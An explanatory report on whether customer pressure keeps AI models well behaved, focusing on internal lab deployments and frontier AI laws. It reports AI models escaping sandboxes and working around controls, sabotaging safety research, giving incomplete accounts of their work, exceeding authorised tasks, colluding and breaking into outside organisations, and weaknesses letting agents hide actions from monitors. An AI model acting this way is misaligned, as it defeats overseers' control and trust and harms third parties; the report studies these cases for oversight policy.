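# AI deployments that escape market discipline

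## The argument that customers keep AI well behaved, and what it depends on

Market discipline is pressure on a developer to fix a product's behaviour because customers complain, pay less or leave. It underlies a familiar argument for optimism about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI): people want AI systems that do what they ask without causing trouble, and companies compete for those people's money, so the systems that succeed commercially will be well behaved. But some AI systems run where ordinary customers cannot see them. Developers use their own models internally, armed forces and government agencies run models on closed networks, and strangers download published models and alter them. Whether those systems behave well depends partly on how market discipline works, and partly on how much of its effect remains in a model that is used without ordinary customers.

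### How a model gets its behaviour

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that produce text one small piece at a time and increasingly carry out actions on a computer the same way. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. The developer first has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing, adjusting the weights after each attempt to make later predictions slightly better. This gives the model knowledge and fluency. A later phase deals with conduct. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they prefer, and further training adjusts the first model's weights to make answers that the second model scores highly more likely.

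Training gives a model a disposition, a tendency to behave a certain way across many situations. Developers learn about it mostly by watching what the model does, because they do not write it into the weights directly and cannot reliably detect it by inspecting them.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data to change its behaviour. A developer may fine-tune a model to repair a fault, and anyone else with access to the weights may fine-tune it for quite different purposes. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open-weight model, and an altered version of it is a derivative. Commercial services usually add product safeguards: filters, monitoring, and classifiers (smaller programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless). These safeguards are separate from the model, so copying the weights to another machine copies the model's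 disposition but not the safeguards, which someone would have to rebuild.

### The argument and the people who make it

The optimist argument requires only that developers want customers, not that they be good people. A model that has had only its first phase of training is a poor product because it may ramble, ignore the question or turn abusive. Much of the training that makes it saleable also makes it follow instructions and decline to help with crimes. Nathan Labenz tested an early "helpful-only" version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to comply with requests but had not given the usual training to refuse harmful ones. He found it "totally amoral". At one point it suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. OpenAI trained the model further before putting it on sale, and the released version was both safer and worth more money.

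Alignment means getting a system to act as its developer or user intends, and "alignment by default" is the idea that this will happen without special effort. According to the market version of the thesis, "Alignment by Default Market", today's routine training techniques may fall short, but ordinary commercial pressure to build useful, reliable, harmless products will lead companies to find better ones. Companies would then solve alignment as a by-product, without new regulation or coordination between them.

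Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, expects consumers and regulators to shape the values of future AI systems more than developers do. Companies that do not cater to their customers usually lose them to companies that do, and the law constrains all of them. Barnett sees both forces already at work on products such as GPT-4, and he sees no strong reason to expect a sharp break when systems become more general. His argument assumes that someone solves the technical side of alignment, so that developers can give a model the values customers want. He also grants that developers' own values would matter more in a highly concentrated industry or, at the extreme, if a government took over AI development and ran it as a monopoly.

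Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a more combative case in 2023. He argued that anyone who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work) should want to solve alignment, because society will not tolerate the deployment of a system that might go catastrophically wrong. In his view, showing that such a system is safe could be the hardest part of bringing it to market. Much of the pressure he described comes from outside the market, from journalists, governments, company boards and the developers' own employees. He thought alignment was solvable for systems more capable than their human supervisors, but that hardly anyone was on course to solve it.

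In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor state the business case plainly: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They predict that people will keep control of AI systems, mainly because companies will find it profitable. They also argue that organisations give a system consequential decisions only after it has performed reliably in less critical work. A robot that stole the paperclips it was sent to fetch would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with more important tasks.

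Narayanan and Kapoor write that market forces will give developers and deployers an adequate incentive to prevent accidents "in many cases", and that safety regulation should fill the gaps. They exclude military AI from their analysis because its classified capabilities and unique dynamics need deeper treatment. They also place little weight on the model's disposition. In their view, alignment training has reduced harmful outputs and helped make language models commercially viable, but it is brittle against people who set out to misuse a model. The main defences therefore belong downstream, in measures such as monitoring, email filtering and limits on what a system can access. This argument assumes a well-run deployment and barely covers a model that has left one.

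### Exit, voice and the four conditions

The economist Albert O. Hirschman gave the classic account of how an organisation learns that its product has got worse in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Some customers stop buying, which Hirschman called exit. Revenue drops, and management has to find out what drove them away. Others complain to management, to some authority above it, or to anyone who will listen, which he called voice.

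A firm learns more from customers who complain (voice) than from customers who leave (exit). First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes Hirschman's remark that exit is impersonal and that the firm learns of its success or failure through "a set of statistics". Lowenstein (2025), writing about Hirschman in the *Wall Street Journal*, gives the example of a restaurant, where the owner learns what went wrong if a diner tells the waitress that the hamburger is overcooked, but has to guess if the diner just never comes back. People complain less when leaving is easy, yet a complaint is effective only if the person making it could leave.

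An AI model does thousands of different things, and a drop in subscriptions does not show which of them annoyed people, but a complaint with a transcript attached does. Engineers therefore probably learn what to retrain mostly from complaints (voice), while cancellations (exit) make the retraining urgent.

Hirschman's account implies that market discipline needs four conditions:

- Observation: someone notices the bad behaviour.
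- Choice: that person can complain or leave.
- Transmission: the news reaches whoever trains the model.
- Incentive: fixing the behaviour pays.

In a restaurant, customer feedback easily reaches the kitchen, which is a few steps from the table. But an AI developer may be separated from the person who uses its model by several contracts, with a reseller and a software company in between.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a programmer asks a coding assistant to tidy up a project folder, and it deletes a directory that held the only copy of a week's work. She notices the missing files within minutes. She can report the problem to the developer or switch to one of two rival products at about the same price. Because the model runs on the developer's servers, engineers can read the log of her session and search for others in which the model issued the same command. They find several hundred.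 The company is trying to sell the assistant to banks, which will not buy a tool that destroys data, so the repair is worth far more than it costs. The engineers write training examples in which the model checks for backups and asks before deleting anything, fine-tune it on them, test the result and release it.

The repair depends on every one of these conditions. She might never have noticed if the assistant had introduced a subtle security flaw instead. If her employer had forbidden every other tool, she could still have complained, but with less leverage. The log might never have reached the developer if the model had run on a sealed network, and the developer could have left her report unaddressed if none of its buyers cared about lost files.

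How the engineers fix the problem also matters. Instead of changing the model, they could have added a safeguard to the product that blocks delete commands until the user confirms them. The programmer would be just as satisfied, but the disposition to delete carelessly would remain in the model's weights and could reappear wherever someone ran the model without the safeguard. Customers press for a product that works and have no particular reason to care which fix they get.

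### What the market rewards

The optimistic argument claims that the market selects for good behaviour in the products customers can observe, and that this behaviour carries over to uses they can't observe. A person can accept the first claim and doubt the second, and even the first needs qualifying.

The argument is best supported where harm is visible and easy to trace. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, also leads its rivals in safety outcomes. Cruise moved faster, had worse outcomes and fell behind. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these commercial results. They also report that losing its licence was a big part of Cruise's decline, so their leading example of market discipline also involves a regulator. They say the market didn't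 discipline social media in the same way because a crash is easy to trace to a car, while a social harm is hard to trace to a recommendation algorithm, and researchers still dispute the evidence. In this report's terms, observation failed. They also list older industries, including meatpacking, mining and steamboats, in which companies competed by cutting safety because customers could not judge it and the harm fell on other people.

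AI products also vary in how easily customers can see their faults. Microsoft's Bing chatbot failed visibly in 2023, when its erratic conversations reached the front page of the *New York Times*. A common reply to Aschenbrenner is that commercial pressure will prevent such embarrassments but do much less about a model that only appears to do what its users want. Customers reward that appearance because it is all they can check.

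Customers may also like things that are bad for them. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws, notes that developers rely on preference-based training partly because products need wide adoption. The same commercial pressure can push a model towards whatever users reward in the moment, including sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The paper suggests that the harm from sycophantic AI could create pressure for something better. But that correction would come only after people had been harmed, and people have kept using engagement-driven media despite its documented harms.

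A different problem arises when the person who pays is not the person who talks to the model. A business that installs a chatbot writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before any customer's message, and those instructions may tell it to maximise sales. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) tested eight leading models in scenarios where such instructions conflicted with users' safety. Six of them failed catastrophically, by the paper's scoring, in between 17 and 41 per cent of the scenarios. They invented safety information and dismissed serious health risks. These percentages come from test scenarios and do not measure how often deployed sales chatbots endanger users. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had no catastrophic failures, so training can produce a model that resists. It is less clear whether customers will demand that training. The customer who can cancel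 the contract is the business that wrote the sales instructions, and it may count the model's compliance as good service.

*Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experimental evidence that optimising language models for market success can itself make them misaligned. Its economic argument is that more persuasive sales pitches or campaign messages benefit whoever deploys the model, while deception usually harms the public rather than the deployer, unless a court finds the deployer liable. This goes further than the sales-chatbot result because here competition for an audience shapes the model itself.

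Another version of the market argument does not need any single model to be aligned. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user who can consult models from many companies. The user and each company have a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is from their point of view. The paper assumes that, for a well-specified task, the user's utility function lies approximately in the convex hull of the companies' functions, meaning that some weighted average of the companies' functions comes close to the user's. When that holds, strategic interaction among the models or their providers can give the user the full benefit of a single perfectly aligned model.

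Suppose two companies each bias their model's advice towards their own cloud service. The biases point in different directions, so a mixture of the models can cancel them. But if every company gains from keeping users in conversation for longer, all the models are biased the same way and no mixture removes the bias. In many settings outside the ordinary market, a user has only one model to consult. The mixture is then just that model, which would have to be aligned already.

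### Where the conditions may fail

The claim that good behaviour carries over is reasonable, because developers often serve many customers with the same weights, and a model that has learned to ask before deleting files will probably ask in an office it has never encountered. But training corrects only the faults that people notice, copying a model's weights does not copy the safeguards around it, and a model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its training. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and regard it as an engineering problem for developers to address during development and throughout deployment. Only experiments can settle how far good behaviour carries over.

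When a condition fails, there is one less reason to expect a model to behave well, though employees, courts, testers, legislators or concern for reputation may supply another. Customers with plenty of choice may still not keep a model well behaved, as the military case illustrates. Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside as an exception, and Sullivan (2026) takes it up in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy writing in his own name, argues that military institutions weaken, and sometimes reverse, the feedback that restrains civilian technology. A judge notices when a chatbot makes up legal citations, but on a battlefield it may be impossible to establish whether a system's output was right, and secrecy keeps outsiders from the data they would need to check.

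The Pentagon has several AI suppliers to choose from. In mid-2025 it signed separate contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. But its AI strategy, which Sullivan quotes, treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". A buyer with that priority can use its freedom to switch suppliers to reward speed. Sullivan is writing mainly about how quickly armed forces adopt AI, so any effect on how developers train their models is an inference from his argument. Commanders also have their own reasons to dislike a system that misfires.

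The conditions come under strain in different ways in other settings:

- Internal deployment, the use of a working system only within the organisation that developed it, takes away the paying customer but may put the person who notices a fault a few desks from the person who can fix it, as with a long-running model at OpenAI.
- A military buyer may want uses that the developer's usage policy (its contractual list of what customers may not do) rules out, and may insist on "any lawful use", a term that permits whatever the law does, which is the background to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.
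- An air-gapped system, meaning one with no connection to outside networks, can fail in front of people who recognise the failure and have no way to send the developer a record of it.
- In a civilian agency, the official who chooses the model is often not the member of the public who has to live with its answers.
- A developer that a government funds or owns may depend more on its patron's approval than on sales.
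- The maker of an open-weight model may never hear from the people who use a derivative of it, and cannot recall the copies they already have.

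## A model used inside the company that made it

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model, a general-purpose system built to work alone for very long periods, was not for sale. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored use of it, during which it acted outside its instructions in ways the company had not foreseen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, is the company's own account of what happened and what it changed.

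### The long-running model at OpenAI

Earlier models usually stopped and reported back when they met a restriction. This one often continued, sometimes by looking for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI describes two cases. In the first, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to report results only on the company's internal chat system, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit publicly. It got past the restrictions on outside access after about an hour and posted the work on a public site. In the second case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. An automated control blocked the first attempt, and the model worked around it, telling the user in its comments that it was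 doing so.

OpenAI quickly closed the public entry, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic that another company was testing on the same contest. Because the fault had revealed a piece of OpenAI's research to others, including a competitor's model, OpenAI had enough reason to want it fixed without pressure from customers.

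OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these behaviours. The company had designed many of its safety controls to check one action at a time and allow it, block it or refer it to the user. Over hours or days, a model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but add up to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept their behaviour in bounds for longer. It therefore trained the model further, which altered the model's disposition. As a safeguard around the model, it built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can halt it, after which the user decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

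To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, without giving a count, and that it judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one of these, the model connected to other machines for no good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The low rating is debatable in the second case, since the command did no damage only because it failed. OpenAI notes that a replay is an imperfect test, because the model may not repeat the same action and the reconstructed setting differs slightly from the original. It restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several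 weeks since.

The repair went much like the one in the hypothetical case of the deleted project folder. People noticed the fault, and the engineers received the full record and changed both the model and the system around it, without any paying customer taking part.

### Why laboratories are their own first customers

The economic case for using a model in-house is strong. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), written for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out that an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour is that of its own researchers. A model that can do part of their work helps to produce the next model sooner. Stix and colleagues argue that at some point this could be worth far more to the company than the revenue from selling access. Keeping its best model off the market also prevents competitors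 from using or studying it, which matters if the first company to reach some level of capability takes most of the market.

Developers also have access to their models before the public does. According to Stix and colleagues, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but released it only in early 2024. The Voice Engine delay was partly out of caution, as OpenAI used the prototype for safety research. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

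Staff want to give the model wide permissions because, to help with research, it may need to read the company's code, run experiments on its computers, and change data or software. Stix and colleagues warn that, without deliberate limits, an internal model could end up with permission to alter its own training or oversight, or those of its successor. They called this only plausible because in April 2025 they had almost no public evidence about what internal models could access.

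Laboratories also keep helpful-only models, such as the early GPT-4 that Labenz tested. Because these models always comply, testers can use them to find out whether a model could give dangerous help, which they can learn little about from a refusal. But Stix and colleagues note that if such a model powers an ordinary internal tool, staff can get answers that the public version would refuse. They also expect some pressure to weaken the safeguards on internal models, because safeguards often reduce what a model can do.

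Outsiders may also not know what a company's unreleased models can do. METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems, gives the example of an image generator without its usual restrictions. People are easier to fool with its pictures if they do not know that it can produce photorealistic images of any scene. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, METR therefore argues that developers should test models before widespread internal use and disclose dangerous capabilities even in unreleased models.

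### How much of the research models now do

Anthropic publishes figures on its own use of Claude, its family of models. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, it reported that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's shared code base in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September it reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, with people supervising, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26 per cent figure.

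METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much the internal use of AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had access to test scores for unreleased models, staffing data and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central finding that scores on an index of model capability had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

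That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which research problems often lack.

In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said that it made them around 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If the company as a whole was moving about twice as fast, either staff overestimate the help or faster individual work does not speed up the company's progress equally. Even a twofold speedup would give a company a strong reason to keep a model running.

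The models responsible had not been released. Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes them as better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR found that human researchers still controlled that process. For at least a few months, only Anthropic's employees could notice what was wrong with its strongest models.

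### Staff as expert users

Employees have a great deal of what Hirschman called voice, the ability to seek improvement by complaining, and they may be good at using it. They know what a correct result looks like, can attach the complete record of a session to a complaint, and often work for the same managers as the people who will retrain the model. AI researchers are also hard to replace, so ignoring them is risky for a company.

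On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes using its models to search customers' past ChatGPT conversations, where their settings allow it, for places where a person's tone turned sour. The models then examine whether something ChatGPT did might have caused the change. This can cover a huge number of conversations, but it starts from an indirect sign of what bothered someone, whereas a colleague using a model inside the company can explain the problem directly.

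Staff have caught at least one fault that automated monitoring missed. In autumn 2026 OpenAI researchers said that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, was doing poor work on safety and alignment research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes their account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The researchers noticed the problem because they knew the work. In most of these sessions the monitors had not flagged the behaviour as misalignment, and the model's written reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform.

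They then built a coding test with matched tasks, framing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing. The gap grew by half when they told the model to be careful. Marcus Williams wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats safety tasks as suspect without openly refusing them.

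This is good evidence that internal feedback can be better than a market's. Few ordinary customers do alignment research, and one who got a bad result would probably have blamed the difficulty of the task. Even so, Astra's fault came to light because some employees happened to do the kind of work it affected. If the model had instead been careless with a hospital's or a small business's data, OpenAI's researchers might have been among the last to find out.

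OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes monitoring internal work as a way to see how models behave on real tasks with substantial access to tools and infrastructure. In one case, a user told an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) not to send chat messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it applied the instruction to monitoring notifications too. But the company cautions that internal use reflects its researchers' ways of working, so its findings may not hold in other settings. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action keep anyone from learning what the model would have done next.

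Outsiders know about many of these cases because OpenAI chose to publish them. On 16 September it adopted a voluntary scheme, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and released six reports with it. Unless disclosure laws require such reports, a company can stop publishing them when they become embarrassing.

### Buyer, seller and judge

When a company uses its own model internally, the same organisation makes the model, benefits from its work and decides whether it is safe enough. Stix and colleagues argue that companies invest in safety before a public release partly because it protects their reputation and makes the product more useful to customers, and that these incentives "are weaker for internal deployment". They also predicted that companies would tend to discover safety problems in internal systems by running into them. OpenAI's experience with the long-running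 model fits that prediction quite well.

A laboratory does want its tools to work. A model that deletes experiments or misreports results slows down research, so the company will pay to fix it. The company has the least incentive to fix faults that endanger other people without slowing its research. Internal users may even resist such fixes. OpenAI says the first version of its safeguards for the long-running model was deliberately conservative, and that it has since been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This is reasonable if the interruptions are unnecessary, but the people who decide that are the ones the safeguards interrupt.

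Company rules leave room for such decisions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee provides oversight. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability. It requires safeguards during development only if the model reaches the more severe "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it.

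Whether an AI company's models have crossed a safety threshold can depend on who judges them. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of its later findings, wrote that the threshold looks to have "already been crossed", in a comment quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

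Nobody has shown that Anthropic read the evidence leniently to avoid the cost of new precautions. The evidence was open to several interpretations, and the company invited METR to check its claim, which a company determined to hide the answer would not do. But Anthropic also controlled what the public could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate commercial reason, but it arises from market competition, and here it reduced what outsiders could check.

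### When internal use harms outsiders

METR argued in 2025 that a company that tolerates faults in powerful AI it uses internally is risking more than its own property. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is to the buyer. But thieves can steal an unreleased AI model, employees can misuse it, and it can take harmful actions while staff are using or training it. Each of these can hurt people who aren't customers.

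Eighteen months later, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts published models and datasets. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, the day it published its account of the long-running model, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. In a brief independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

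Unlike a dissatisfied customer, Hugging Face could not have protected itself by cancelling a subscription, even if it had one, because the test was running on OpenAI's computers. It could go public, and it did so before OpenAI had identified the source.

The expert users were no help either, because in an automated test there may be no user following the work. OpenAI had been monitoring internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this monitoring had not covered every training run or other run in which models used tools.

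OpenAI's agents also affected organisations other than Hugging Face. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That count covers incidents of any severity, so it does not mean there were 100 more break-ins on the scale of July's. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A month later, it wrote that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

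### What the companies gave up

OpenAI's response to the breach is the best evidence that a laboratory will not always put research speed first. It immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well) on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that the expanded monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors.

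Some of the slowdown followed from rules OpenAI had already written. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said at the time that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the company was restricting its own use of the model because of what the model might be able to do.

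A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found previously unknown routes. It fixed these and resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

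OpenAI paused the long-running model because of what it had seen during its own limited deployment, before any customer or outside victim had complained. It took the July measures after an attack on another company, which had already made the attack public. By September OpenAI was also under much closer scrutiny than in the spring. The record supports a fairly optimistic view of internal feedback when people use a model and look at its work, and a less optimistic view of it in automated runs.

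### The model OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI planned to start selling GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and to put it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. It had designed the model to handle complex work with less human help, but shelved the release at the end of September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests, the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

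A developer therefore gave up a flagship product before any customer could complain. The decision was still a response to the market, just as a restaurant responds to its diners when it throws away spoiled fish they never see. Market discipline would be weak if it worked only after people had been hurt.

OpenAI seems to have had its customers in mind. Businesses would hate the faults in an assistant, since they cannot safely delegate work to software that exceeds its authority and misreports the result. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the company holds models to a particularly high bar when it releases them to users, which suggests a lower bar for models that stay inside. Jain also described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off, which is how one would expect a seller to think about product quality.

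But OpenAI had reasons besides customer reaction to shelve the model that month. It was in the middle of the September pause, it had spent the summer explaining the Hugging Face breach, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined calls for slower AI development. A model that acted beyond its authority in a customer's office could have brought lawsuits and new regulation as well as cancelled contracts. Since all these pressures favoured shelving the model, we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed. Expected customer reaction probably explains a substantial part of the decision, because the faults were so closely tied to what OpenAI was planning to sell.

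On 17 November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document for its next two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI released them anyway. It was evidently prepared to sell a model with some tendency to report its work incompletely, though not one that behaved as GPT-6.1 Astra had.

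OpenAI was also using the GPT-6.2 models internally, under controls that thezvi describes as similar to those for outside users. That counts against the prediction that internal safeguards would be weaker, at least for models intended for sale. The point is harder to extend to models that a company never means to sell. Stix and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, which has announced that its only goal and only product is a safe system far more capable than people. If the company keeps to that plan, its staff will probably be the only users of every model it builds along the way, and it will have no release date at which to consider what customers would accept.

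## Laws that reach models no customer has seen

Most product safety rules start to apply only when a product is released, so they don't cover a model that a company never releases. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have tried to address this in new laws on the most powerful AI models, and each of these laws covers at least some internal use. A hypothetical case helps show how far they can replace pressure from customers.

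Suppose a laboratory finishes training a new model in December 2026. From January through June 2027, its staff in all four places use the model to write code and run experiments, but the laboratory does not sell it. The laboratory had over $500 million in revenue in 2026 and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train the model. Both figures exceed the thresholds in all three state laws, so the model counts as a "frontier model" and the laboratory as a "large frontier developer".

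### What the laboratory would owe, and when

Of the state laws, only California's SB 53 is already in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act starts on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026, and that version is closer to California's law than the original was, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which also starts on 1 January 2027, although some of its duties begin in 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a Code of Practice describes them in detail for the developers that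 sign it.

| Law | What the laboratory owes from January to June 2027 | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework that covers internal use; risk summaries about every three months; a protected channel for safety staff | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration; a published framework; risk summaries on a schedule the state accepts | 72 hours |
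| Illinois SB 315 | Registration; risk summaries (framework and outside audit only from 2028) | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably a safety framework and risk assessment throughout the model's life | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

None of the state laws requires a public report on the new model during these six months, because the report is due when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. The public instead gets the framework, a document that sets out how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the framework to cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model will get around the oversight meant to control it.

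The laboratory writes these rules itself, but it must follow them or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives it some of the incentive that customers would otherwise provide. Each penalty is small, at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a public case would probably matter more.

The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services and describe any assessment the developer has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. They transmit information about that risk, but to a state office rather than to the engineers who train the model. The developer may choose a different reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. In New York, the State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which amended the RAISE Act, requires the state to agree to any such change. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current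 guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

The incident reporting rules cover only some harmful incidents. All three state laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Smaller harms count as critical safety incidents if someone dies or is hurt because a person tampered with a model's weights or the developer lost control of the model. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall outside both categories. The laboratory would have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's long-running model disclosed in a message to its user that it was working around a control, so its conduct might not have met that definition either.

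SB 53 also makes it easier for some employees to raise concerns. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager. A large developer must also let these staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response. But the employees who notice a fault are often ordinary users of the model. A software engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law.

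New York and Illinois will require a laboratory to file a disclosure statement before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state, even if the model has no customers. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. The statement identifies the company, its offices, main owners and contacts. New York's statute does not require it to list the company's models, though the state may ask for more information. The statute covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so a laboratory could avoid it by keeping a model away from staff and computers there.

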